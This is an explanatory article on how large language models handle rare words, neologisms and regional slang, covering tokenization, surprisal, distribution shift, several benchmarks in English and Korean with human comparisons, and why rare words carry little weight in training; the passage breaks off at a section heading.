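# How language models handle rare and newly coined expressions

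## What counts as a novel expression for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers train them on huge collections of existing documents, such as web pages, books and computer code. But people keep coining words, giving old ones new uses and adopting phrases that outsiders cannot understand. A model's training text therefore contains few examples of rare expressions and none of those that appeared after the text was collected. People often conclude that language models must handle such expressions poorly.

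A *novel expression* is a word, sense or fixed phrase that is absent from a model's training text or very rare in it. The same word can therefore be novel for one model and ordinary for another. The narrower term *neologism* means a recent coinage, or a new sense of an old word, that a community has begun to share.

### How a model reads and stores language

During training, a language model receives the opening of a document and outputs a probability for each item that could come next. Course notes from Calvin University describe the aim as minimising surprise, which means assigning as much probability as possible to what actually came next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, uses the example of a text that starts "Mary had". The model receives "Mary" and predicts the next word. A procedure called backpropagation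 then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make "had" a more likely prediction, and the model goes on to predict the third word from "Mary had". Teaching slides from Stanford University explain that the program generates text by computing the probabilities, drawing one item from them, appending it and repeating the process.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are often fragments of words. In Anthropic's lesson *Tokens*, the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." is 20 tokens if each character is a token, 4 if each word is, and 5 under the usual compromise, which keeps common words whole and splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". The list of possible tokens cannot change after training, so a newly coined word never gets its own token in an existing model. The model instead receives the word as a string of existing tokens.

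*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a token is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

surprisal(w) = −log p(w | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. When a word has several tokens, researchers add their surprisals, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), so a coinage split into two tokens with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5 has a surprisal of 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3. High surprisal doesn't always indicate novelty, because an everyday word in an odd place also has high surprisal. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between surprisal and people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Word frequency is part of the problem,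 and it is the confound in the title of *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026).

When a model answers a question about a word, it can draw on its weights or its input. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls what the weights hold "parametric memory". The input, or context, is everything the model can currently read, including the user's message, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that software has added. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory. The limit for Claude Fable 5.1 is a million tokens, roughly 555,000 words according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Reading the input doesn't change the weights. If a user explains a slang word, the model can use it for the rest of that conversation, but in a later conversation the word is as unfamiliar as before unless the software saved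 a note and puts it back into the input.

A model's training text also has a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic cautiously defines the cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, still offered that month, had a cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview*, which covers the newer Fable 5.2, gives June 2026 for the whole current range, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. No word that first spread in August 2026 is in any of these models' weights. A word that spread in the last weeks before a cutoff is an in-between case, because most text containing it comes after the cutoff.

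### Most sentences are new

An expression is not hard for a language model just because it is new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how much of ordinary human writing a training corpus already contains. They indexed the Pile, which holds 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email, and compared it with 500 documents that people wrote after its collection ended, some from Reddit and some from scientific papers. Only 5% of the two-token sequences in these documents were missing from the Pile, but 98% of the ten-token sequences and 100% of the hundred-token sequences were missing. On average, the longest sequence ending at a given point in a document that also occurred in the Pile was 4.7 tokens long.

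Almost every sentence longer than a few words that a user types is absent from the model's training data. The same is true of much of what models write. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that runs of more than six words in model-written text were almost always new, even with the far weaker models of the time.

Such sentences probably cause no special difficulty because their parts are familiar and combine in familiar ways. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on natural language processing, defines compositionality as the ability to systematically recombine learned elements to map new inputs to the correct output. A novel expression is hard when this recombination fails, either because a part is unfamiliar or because the parts are all familiar but combining them in the usual way gives the wrong meaning.

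### Four kinds of novelty

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, sort the 2,505 recent English items in their NEO-BENCH benchmark into new forms, blends and new senses. Fixed phrases should form a fourth class.

The clearest kind of novel expression is a new form with a new meaning, such as "long covid", which names the symptoms that persist after a Covid-19 infection. Neither the condition nor the word "covid" existed before 2020, so even an excellent knowledge of older English would not have been enough to work out the meaning.

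"Doomscrolling", which means spending far too long reading bad news online, combines two familiar words. A reader who sees it for the first time can guess roughly what it means, though perhaps not exactly, since neither "doom" nor "scrolling" refers to news.

An old word can also be novel when it is used in a new sense. Drivers of electric cars sometimes use "ice" to mean a petrol or diesel car that is taking up a charging space. The word is common, so its form doesn't show that the sense is new.

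The last kind is the fixed phrase whose meaning can't be worked out from its words. A customer who orders an "angel shot" is telling the bartender in code that they are unsafe and need help. One model that Zheng and colleagues tested defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, a sensible reading of the two words.

The borders are soft. "Long covid" itself consists of two words, and once "covid" had become familiar a reader could half guess the rest.

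### Distribution shift

Researchers in machine learning have a general name for a mismatch between the data in training and the data in use: *distribution shift*. Write P for the distribution of the training data and Q for the distribution in use. Every example has an input x and an output y. For an expression, x can be the expression in its sentence, and y what it means there. The joint probability splits into two factors,

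P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and either factor can differ between training and use.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). In *concept shift*, the same input calls for a different output, so Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, to show that meaning can change with place as well as time. The 2022 review calls concept shift "label shift", but other work, such as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), uses that term for a change in how common each output is.

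Inputs outside the training range, where Q(x) is above zero and P(x) is zero, are an extreme case of a change in P(x) and need separate treatment. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) list the opposite condition, "overlap", among the standard assumptions behind corrections for shift. Overlap requires the ratio Q(x)/P(x) to be finite, so that any text that can turn up in use could also have turned up in training. A common correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data, but without overlap there is no example to give weight to.

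"Doomscrolling" is mainly a change in P(x), because the combination is new but English compounds still get their meaning as before. "Ice" is a change in P(y | x), since the same three letters have taken on another meaning. So is "angel shot", at least where a literal reading was available before. "Long covid" falls outside the range for any model whose training text ends before 2020, because that text contains no relation between form and meaning that could carry over. An ordinary new sentence is another draw from P and involves no shift.

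This matching is a simplification. A language model's output at one step is part of its input at the next, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that changes in P(x) therefore translate directly into changes in P(y | x) in language modelling. For example, once drivers use "ice" for a car, the words around it also change. A probability of zero also describes only the training data, since the model itself gives every string of tokens some probability, however small.

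New expressions are only one kind of shift that language models face. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts new dialects, laws and software tools. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured the total effect of shifts in web text, using three large corpora with pages going back to 2013. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested it on the other years. The gap in performance between each model and the one trained on the test year was smallest for neighbouring years and grew with distance. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text, as it is for every model in use. Their measure averages over all tokens, so it doesn't separate the effect of new expressions from that of new topics or styles.

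### Rare is not the same as new

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes a drop in performance to three sources: more inputs that are hard but familiar, a changed relation between input and outcome, and inputs "infrequent or unseen during training". For words, it is better to treat "infrequent" and "unseen" separately. A rare expression seldom occurs in the training text, while a new one does not occur there at all. A model may well have learned the meaning of a rare word in training, though how much it learns from a handful of examples is an open question. It has to get the meaning of a new word from the word's parts, the surrounding text or a document that someone supplies.

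An expression can move from one group to the other. "Doomscrolling" may be new for a model whose training text ends in 2019 and is presumably ordinary for one whose training text runs to June 2026. Age is also an unreliable guide, because a regional word for a farm tool may be centuries old and still rare in every model's training text.

A researcher needs the training text to be certain whether an expression is new to a model or only rare. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* counted how often each of its target words had occurred at successive points in the training of the Pythia models, which was possible because their training data is public. The data for many large models is not public, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* warns that this makes it hard to establish whether a model had never seen a supposedly novel test word.

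### What the written record leaves out

An expression can also be missing from the training text even if thousands of people use it daily. Web crawlers collect public pages, so they miss everyday conversations and private group chats, and they find little from small communities that talk mostly in person. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* points out that no single corpus can represent the linguistic experience of all speakers. Nobody can directly count how much language goes unrecorded.

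Even on the public web, what gets into a corpus depends on which sites the crawler visits. Thomas and colleagues found that in 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in one of their corpora and tripled in the other two. This happened because Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, widened its coverage that year. A word can therefore look new in a corpus just because the crawler has started visiting sites where people already used it.

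Different sources also yield different words. Zheng and colleagues gathered candidates from Reddit, news articles and earlier datasets. Only about 5% of the Reddit words, 1% of the news phrases and 3% of the older entries also appeared among the candidates from the other two sources. Fewer than half of the items on the final list were in Urban Dictionary, a crowdsourced dictionary of slang. New senses make up only 217 of the 2,505 items when the counts from each source are added together. Some of that scarcity may be real, but new senses are also harder to detect because they add no new string to count. Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, compared published writing with Twitter and found that growing interest in a topic may contribute less to the creation of new words on Twitter. They suspect that the two settings favour different ways of forming words.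 If so, a corpus with a lot of edited prose under-represents certain types of coinage as well as certain speakers.

Print also lags behind use. New words commonly spread in online communities, and newspapers may adopt them much later, if ever. One automated Twitter account posts each word when it first appears in the *New York Times*, which is seldom the word's first use anywhere. A model's knowledge of current speech is therefore more out of date than its cutoff date suggests. Slang that teenagers used throughout 2025 may barely have appeared in writing by June 2026.

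### Three claims in one

The charge that language models handle novel expressions poorly combines three claims, and each needs its own test.

1. Models do not know such expressions. This is a claim about recall. The test is to give a model the expression alone, without web search, and ask what it means, so that only the weights can supply the answer.
2. Models cannot work such expressions out. This is a claim about inference from context. The test is to put the expression into a passage from which a careful reader could recover the meaning, and to check the model's interpretation.
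3. Models do not produce such expressions. This is a claim about what they write, and the test is to look for fresh coinages and unusual wording in their output and compare it with human text.

A model can fail one of these tests and pass another. A model that learned nothing about "angel shot" in training will fail to recall its meaning, but may still infer it from a story in which a woman on a bad date orders one and the bartender quietly calls her a taxi. Another model might define "doomscrolling" correctly but never coin a similar expression itself.

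## How much worse do models do on new words?

A low score on new words means little by itself, since the same model may do badly on old ones too. Researchers need a comparison, and the simplest is to change only one word in a sentence.

### Changing a single word

Zheng and colleagues ran this experiment for NEO-BENCH in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. They took 100 sentences containing neologisms from social media, news articles and dictionaries. Annotators then wrote a second version of each sentence, replacing the neologism with a familiar word. Seven systems translated both versions from English into Chinese: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing, DeepL and two smaller open models, ALMA 7B and M2M100. Five people fluent in both languages, given a definition of each neologism, labelled each translation as good or, if it had errors, by its worst error.

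GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the three commercial translators translated 34–47% of the sentences correctly with the neologism and 67–73% without it. Mistranslations were the most common error, followed by literal translations. For example, one system was given a sentence about how the environment cannot break down "forever chemicals", toxic compounds that hardly ever decay. Its Chinese translation meant that the environment cannot always break down chemicals, because the system did not treat the two ordinary English words as a single term.

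One weakness of the comparison is that the substitutes are not synonyms. The annotators could use any word that fitted the sentence, "regardless of topic". Exact synonyms were seldom available, because people tend to coin words where the language has none, and a paraphrase would often have been too long for the sentence. But a familiar English word usually has a Chinese equivalent, while many neologisms do not. To translate "fossilflation", a translator has to rephrase the sentence to say that fossil fuel prices are rising. Even a professional who knew the word would find that harder than translating its substitute. The gap of roughly 30 points therefore reflects both the difficulty of understanding the word and the difficulty of expressing it in Chinese.

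Zheng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could pick each of the 100 words to fill a gap in a passage, define the word, and recognise a correct definition of it. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 words, but produced good translations for only 34 of those (53%). It produced good translations for 12 of the other 36 (33%), so knowing the meaning evidently helped. Yet 53% is well below what any of the five leading systems achieved on the familiar twins. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's knowledge of a neologism is specific to the task. The lack of Chinese equivalents could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

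The systems also translated neologisms from before 2020 correctly less often than the familiar words, though they tended to do worse still on newer ones. Many of the older neologisms must have been in the training text of at least some of the systems, so absence from the training text can't fully explain the gap, even in this small sample.

### Defining and predicting new English words

In a larger test without translation, NEO-BENCH asked 16 models questions such as "What is doomscrolling?" about 750 neologisms. GPT-4 defined 83.5% of them correctly, GPT-3.5 74.5%, Llama-2 70B 62.0% and the older GPT-J 6B 34.1%. GPT-4 also marked the answers, which is not ideal, but its marks agreed well with a person's on a sample of 100.

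When GPT-4 failed to define a word, it usually gave a wrong definition. It left the answer blank or responded that it did not recognise the word in only 18 of its 124 failures. GPT-3.5 did so in about half of its 191 failures. A user who doesn't know the word has no easy way to spot a wrong definition.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much probability nine open models gave to the new words. They took 422 passages with a gap and filled each gap in turn with the neologism, a familiar substitute and 5,000 common words. They ranked the versions from lowest to highest perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens higher probability on average. The substitute came 45th on average and the neologism 463rd, even though many of the passages had originally contained the neologism.

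High perplexity did not reliably go with poor understanding, however. Of the three types in NEO-BENCH, new forms with new meanings, such as "long covid", had the highest perplexity but the most correct definitions and translations. New senses of old words had the lowest perplexity and the fewest correct definitions and translations. For example, models predict the word "ice" easily but tend to define it as frozen water rather than give its new sense.

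GPT-4's training data probably included many of the words in NEO-BENCH, since many were popular enough to show up in search trends. NEO-BENCH also did not sort its results by whether each word came before or after a given model's cutoff, so GPT-4's 83.5% does not measure how well it handled words that were absent from its training data.

### Splitting the words at each model's cutoff

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) makes that division for Korean. Similar benchmarks exist for other languages, including CNeo-Bench for Chinese, but of the benchmarks the paper compares, only KoAGE dates every word and reports separate results for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

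The researchers built a list of 4,271 neologisms from newspapers, messenger chats, video comments, community posts, recorded conversations and specialist books. A program generated millions of candidates from the documents and search results, and language models checked the highest-ranked ones against dated examples of their use. A Korean-language expert then reviewed 200 accepted items without knowing which were controls and agreed with 95.5% of the decisions. Each word has a year of first attestation, which is the year of the earliest dated use the researchers could find. The list omits new senses of old words because they are hard to date.

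Korean is a demanding language for testing models on new words because speakers readily shorten words to single syllables and join them. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, combines one syllable from each of three longer words, so a reader who has never seen it has very few clues to its meaning.

The researchers tested 21 models on the words first recorded in 2020 or later. Thirteen were proprietary: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 sol; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5; Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite; and four models from the Korean Solar and HyperCLOVA X families. The other eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen and EXAONE families, with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the study's percentages may not hold for them.

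Three of the tasks concern understanding, and two others test whether models can coin words.

1. In the definition task, the model writes a one-sentence definition, either from the word alone or with one real sentence that uses it. The instructions tell it to answer "don't know" rather than guess. Another company's model marks the answer as exact, partial or wrong, and only exact answers count.
2. In the choice task, the model fills a gap in a real sentence from four options. The wrong options are a neologism formed in the same way, a candidate that had failed the checks for the word list, and a near-synonym that clashes with the context.
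3. In the formation task, the model identifies how speakers made the word, for instance by compounding, blending or abbreviation. It sees either the word alone or the word with its definition.

The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Task | Proprietary, before cutoff | Proprietary, after cutoff | Open-weight, before cutoff | Open-weight, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
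| Define it with one usage sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose it for a gap in a sentence | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |
| Identify its formation | 53.9 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Identify its formation, given the definition | 57.2 | 59.3 | 25.1 | 31.1 |

Models are much worse at recalling the meanings of Korean words from after the cutoff. Proprietary models defined about a third as many of these words as of the earlier ones, and open-weight models defined almost none. The same proprietary models scored only about eight points lower on the later words in the choice task, so they can still handle new words when given options.

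The 11.1% overstates how many later words the models had learned, because they could guess some meanings from the words' parts. Kim and colleagues sorted the later words by how transparent they are. Proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent words, 4.8% of those in the middle and 1.9% of the most opaque. Guessing from form would produce this pattern, whereas leaked training text would presumably have helped with opaque words as well.

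The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash defined 64.9% of the earlier words and 25.8% of the later ones, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 40.8% and 11.2%, and Solar Pro 4 defined 30.0% and 1.2%. For some models, the score may depend as much on how often they attempt an answer as on how many words they have learned, because "don't know" counts as wrong. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, defined only 1.2% of the earlier words from the word alone, but 29.2% with a usage sentence. EXAONE 3.0, which is older and about a quarter of the size, defined 22.5% from the word alone. It seems unlikely that the newer model had learned fewer words. Answering "don't know" more often would explain its results.

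### How far to trust the Korean figures

The strict marking explains part of the gap between defining a word and choosing it. On the 1,225 words that appeared in both tasks, proprietary models gave exact definitions for 50.3% when they had a usage sentence. About another 30% of their definitions were partly right, meaning they described something related but with a different scope or focus. The models chose the right option for 90.4% of the same words. Choosing is also easier because a model can eliminate options without clearly knowing the answer. Still, random guessing would score 25%, and proprietary models reached 85.9% even on words they had failed to define from the word alone, so they were getting some information from the sentence.

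Uncertain dates are a more obvious worry. A word may have circulated for months before its first recorded use, and a company's stated cutoff may not match the end of its model's training data. To check, Kim and colleagues counted only words first attested at least a year after the cutoff. Proprietary models with a documented cutoff defined 10.1% of these, compared with 11.5% of all words first attested after the cutoff and 34.8% of earlier words. Borderline cases therefore do not explain the drop. For models without a published cutoff, including all but one of the open-weight models, the researchers used the month of release. Some words counted as "earlier" for those models may have appeared after their training data ended, which would make their drop look smaller than it is.

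The samples are small for the newest models, because few new words had accumulated since their cutoffs. GPT-5.6 sol scored 100% on later words in the choice task, but there were only 22 of them. It scored 19.5% when defining 82 later words, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The test conditions also held the models back somewhat. Most models with adjustable reasoning ran at their lowest setting, and each request contained ten words. These choices keep costs down and treat the models alike, but they don't show how well a model could do with one difficult word and time to reason. The main tests didn't allow web search, which narrowed the gap in a separate trial.

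The Korean scores are not directly comparable to GPT-4's 83.5% on English words, because the languages, word lists and scoring methods differ. Most models were trained on far more English than Korean, which may partly explain the low Korean scores. This imbalance is less likely to explain the drop at the cutoff, because each model's general ability in Korean is the same on both sides of it.

### Words from the year of the cutoff

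Models start to do worse on new words years before their training cutoff. Among words that Kim and colleagues had collected from the web, GPT-5, which has a cutoff of September 2024, defined 65% of those from 2020, 58% from 2021, 46% from 2022, 35% from 2023, 28% from 2024, 23% from 2025 and 24% from 2026. Nearly all of the decline came before the cutoff, with no visible sharp drop at the cutoff itself.

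In an analysis of five models, each defined only 13–30% of the words first attested in the year its training text ends. The researchers call this range striking because it held regardless of the model's overall ability.

Three models defined words from their cutoff year only slightly more often than words from after their cutoff, which they can't have read. Claude Sonnet 5 defined 12.6% of the cutoff-year words and 11.2% of the later ones, GPT-5.6 sol 22.1% and 19.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash 30.0% and 25.8%. These models knew hardly more about the cutoff-year words than they could work out from form alone. This is partly because their cutoffs fall in January or February, so their training text misses most of that year. GPT-5 is a better test because its training text covers about two-thirds of 2024. It defined 29.9% of the words from that year and 21.2% of later ones, so it gained something from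 those months, but not a lot, probably because most text containing such recent words comes after the cutoff.

Some models fall well below the 13–30% band. GPT-3.5 Turbo defined 0.5% of the words from its cutoff year, Solar Pro 4 defined 1.1% and Solar Pro 2 defined 2.9%. The average for the eleven proprietary models with a documented cutoff was 14.1%.

### Why a definition adds so little

In the formation task, giving proprietary models a correct definition along with the word raised their accuracy by 10.8 points for later words but only 3.3 points for earlier ones. Oddly, with the definition, they did slightly better on the later words than on the earlier ones.

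Kim and colleagues explain this as resistance, meaning that a model already has an analysis of a familiar word and the definition does not override it. They also gave four models the word's actual components along with the definition. For GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this corrected only 20–31% of the earlier words they still had wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with the components, falling from 80.9% to 70.6%.

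A simpler explanation for much of the result is that a definition can help only if it contains something the model lacks. For earlier words, the definition added 0.2 points when the model had already defined the word correctly and 5.3 points when it had not been able to. The researchers had also removed wording from the definitions that revealed how the word was formed. Being told that *gapbunssa* means a sudden awkward silence helps someone who doesn't know the word guess which longer words its syllables come from, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the meaning.

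That doesn't explain all the remaining errors. About 9% of the earlier words stayed wrong whatever information the models received. These errors clustered at the boundaries between derivation and compounding and between abbreviation and blending, where human annotators also disagree, so some of them reflect the difficulty of the classification itself. Models scored about two points higher on later words than on earlier ones, but that difference is too small to support a theory, especially since nine of the thirteen proprietary models had fewer than 150 later words in this task.

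The finding matters mainly because it shows that a model can define a word correctly and still misidentify how people formed it. But how a word is formed also affects how often models can define it. Among earlier words, proprietary models defined 39.3% of fixed noun sequences, which leave their parts intact, but only 28.0% of blends and 23.1% of abbreviations. Colloquial words were harder than official or institutional ones largely because half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations.

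### Rare words from before the cutoff

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that models can do poorly even on words that were a few years old when their training ended, so the cutoff is not the only problem. The benchmark contains 1,785 Korean neologisms that first appeared in online news between July 2019 and June 2024. Lexicographers selected 1,269 of them from more than 1.6 million automatically extracted candidates, most of which were fragments and misspellings, and added 516 that they had found by hand.

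The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, Solar Pro 3 and Solar-10.7B, two EXAONE models, two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to choose a neologism to fill a gap in a sentence, reconstruct the words a blend or abbreviation was formed from, sort neologisms by subject, and write dictionary definitions.

GPT-5.4 did best overall. It chose the right word out of five for 66.2% of the gaps, compared with an average of 47.3% for all nine models. Most wrong answers were the one wrong option that the researchers had selected to be plausible in the context. On the reconstruction task, GPT-5.4 scored 50.0 out of 100, and the average was 26.9. Its definitions scored 7.5 out of 10 when it saw only the word and 8.7 when it also saw a usage example. Gemini graded the definitions and gave somewhat higher scores than the lexicographer who checked a sample.

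Eight of the nine models came out in 2024 or later, after many of the words had appeared, and GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, almost two years after the newest word appeared. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the cutoff can't be the only cause of the low scores, and that the rarity of the words may be another.

This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not compare frequent neologisms with rare ones. It also relies on release dates, and a model's training text can end a year or so before its release, so the argument is good for GPT-5.4 but less secure for the models from 2024. Some of the tasks are hard with any vocabulary, so the researchers also gave the models one of the sorting tasks with ordinary nouns from a dictionary. The models did substantially better on those, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain their results on new words.

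Kim and colleagues measured rarity more directly, by counting how many documents in their own collection had mentioned each word by a model's cutoff year. The median was six documents for words up to a year old at the cutoff and fourteen for words at least five years old. Among words of similar age, the models were better at defining those with more mentions. When the researchers fitted both factors together for five models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each unit of the logarithm of mentions and by 3.5 points for each year of age.

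The count only approximates a word's frequency in the models' training text, so the separate effect of age may just reflect mentions in documents that the researchers didn't have. But the direction is clear enough, and it fits the steady decline in GPT-5's scores before its cutoff. Models do better on words older than the cutoff mainly because people have had more time to use them in writing.

### Regional slang

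Regional slang is often rare without being new. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested 377 slang expressions from Australian and Indian English, including "prepone", which in India means to move an event to an earlier time, and "far out", an Australian expression of surprise.

The seven models were all small, with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. Three were older models built to fill in missing words (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa), and four came from the Granite, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. When the models had to supply the missing expression without any options, they gave the right one about 2% of the time. Telling them to use slang from the region raised this to only about 4%. With four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did better on Indian expressions (54%) than on Australian ones (44%).

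The 2% is so low mostly because the scoring accepted only the exact expression. In a sentence where someone exclaims something and then complains about the price of a concert ticket, "far out" fits, but so do "wow" and many ruder expressions, and an Australian might use any of them. Dilsiz and colleagues examined the worst answers of one model, Olmo, and found that most were not nonsense. Olmo had often kept the general tone but used a word with no regional flavour. The 49% is better evidence of weak knowledge, because the right answer was on the list the models chose from. It applies to models that run on a laptop and is not a finding about GPT-5.6 or Claude.

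### Would people do any better?

People also fail to understand slang they have never heard. Someone who has never been to India may not know "prepone", and many Koreans would presumably struggle with abbreviations teenagers use in group chats. It seems unfair to count such failures against a model without considering how people would do on the same expressions.

Kim and colleagues compared each model with itself, on words from before and after its cutoff, so the fall from 34.7% to 11.1% is a real loss of performance whatever a person would score. But any claim that models are worse than people needs human scores for comparison. Zheng and colleagues write that humans "easily adapt to language change", but they didn't test how well people understood the neologisms. The people in their study wrote the test material and rated the translations. In Kim and colleagues' study, people checked the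 word list and the marking. Dilsiz and colleagues used one native speaker from each country to remove bad entries.

Lee and colleagues gave four of the tests, with 50 words in each, to twenty native Korean speakers, ten of them linguistics majors. The models answered the same questions. In the two sorting tests, people and models had to find the one word out of five that belonged to a different subject. The scores below are percentages.

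| | Choose the word for a gap | Reconstruct the source words | Sort by general subject | Sort by specialist field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics majors | 75.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| Other speakers | 62.6 | 50.2 | 61.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0 | 19.8 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

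The linguistics majors did statistically significantly better than GPT-5.4 at choosing the word and at reconstructing its sources. The other speakers did about as well as GPT-5.4 on these two tests. GPT-5.4 significantly outperformed both the other speakers and the twenty people as a whole at sorting words by specialist field. The smaller models scored much lower than both groups of people on all four tests.

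The objection has some force, since a score of 60% on new words is close to the 62.6% that ordinary native speakers got. The best model in this study did worse only than people with training in linguistics, and only on two of the tests. The small models did worse than both groups on every test.

The study used only 20 people and 50 words, and it did not ask people to define words without any context, the condition in which models did worst in Kim and colleagues' study. The words also came from national news, so no speaker had a special advantage. Slang from a particular school or online game would divide people much more sharply, into members who know it perfectly and outsiders who don't know it at all, and an average over both groups would describe neither. A model that recalls a tenth of such words might look well informed compared with an outsider, but members would notice the nine-tenths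 it missed.

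## Why do rare words leave a weak trace in training?

Results from KoNeoBench and KoAGE suggest that models handle rare words less well, even when the words are older than the model's knowledge cutoff. The basic reason is that a word contributes to training roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, and most words hardly ever occur.

### How rare most words are

*Zipf's law* is a rule of thumb about word counts. Rank the words of a large text from the most to the least frequent, and the frequency of the word at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k. The tenth word is about a tenth as common as the first. Dividing by the sum of all these fractions turns them into shares of the text:

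share of word k = 1/(z · k), where z = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

Here d is the number of distinct words. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, found this a reasonable approximation for a vocabulary of 10,000 words in a corpus of web pages.

In a corpus of one billion words, with one million distinct words, z is about 14.4, and the expected count at rank k is about 69.5 million divided by k.

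| Rank | Expected count | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,500,000 | 1 word in 14 |
| 100 | 695,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 6,950 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 70 | 1 in 14 million |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. The formula predicts that the 2,500 most frequent words make up 58% of this corpus, but *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) found that they make up about 75% of two real web corpora, which leaves less text for all other words. A larger corpus raises every count, but it also adds more words that occur only once or twice.

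Rare words are common as a group, however. In the example, the 900,000 words below rank 100,000 together make up 16% of the text, although a reader seldom meets the same one twice.

### A word's share of the training signal

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the average surprisal over all N tokens of the training text. For simplicity, treat each word as one token:

L = (1/N) · Σ −log p(word i | preceding text)

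Now group the terms by word. If word v occurs n(v) times with an average surprisal of ℓ(v), the same loss is

L = Σ (n(v)/N) · ℓ(v)

with one term for each distinct word. Every training step moves the model's weights in a direction that reduces L. That direction is a sum of the directions that would help each word, and each word's part carries the weight n(v)/N. The word at rank 100 therefore has 10,000 times the weight of the word at rank 1,000,000. The rare word is harder to predict, but even if its average surprisal is 12 and the common word's is 3, its share of the loss is still 2,500 times smaller.

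*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show how slowly plain gradient descent learns rare words. Each word has its own parameter, and each step multiplies the remaining error on word k by (1 − α · share of word k), where α is the step size. If α is set to remove the error on the most common word in one step, a word 10,000 times rarer keeps 99.99% of its error at each step, so halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. Larger steps would make training unstable on the common word. Plain gradient descent also made little or no progress on the rarest words when training a small GPT-2 model.

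Developers normally use a different method, Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter by the size of its recent gradients. In the GPT-2 experiment, Adam made progress on words of every frequency, so rare words are at less of a disadvantage than the raw weights suggest. But if only six sentences use a word, the model still has only those six from which to learn its meaning, however much each one changes the model's parameters.

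*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examines the lists of numbers that models store for their tokens. Each encounter changed a rare word's numbers more than a common word's, but the rare word's numbers took longer to settle and kept traces of their random starting values. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), one small model scored no better than chance on words it had seen once.

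### When a model learns a token

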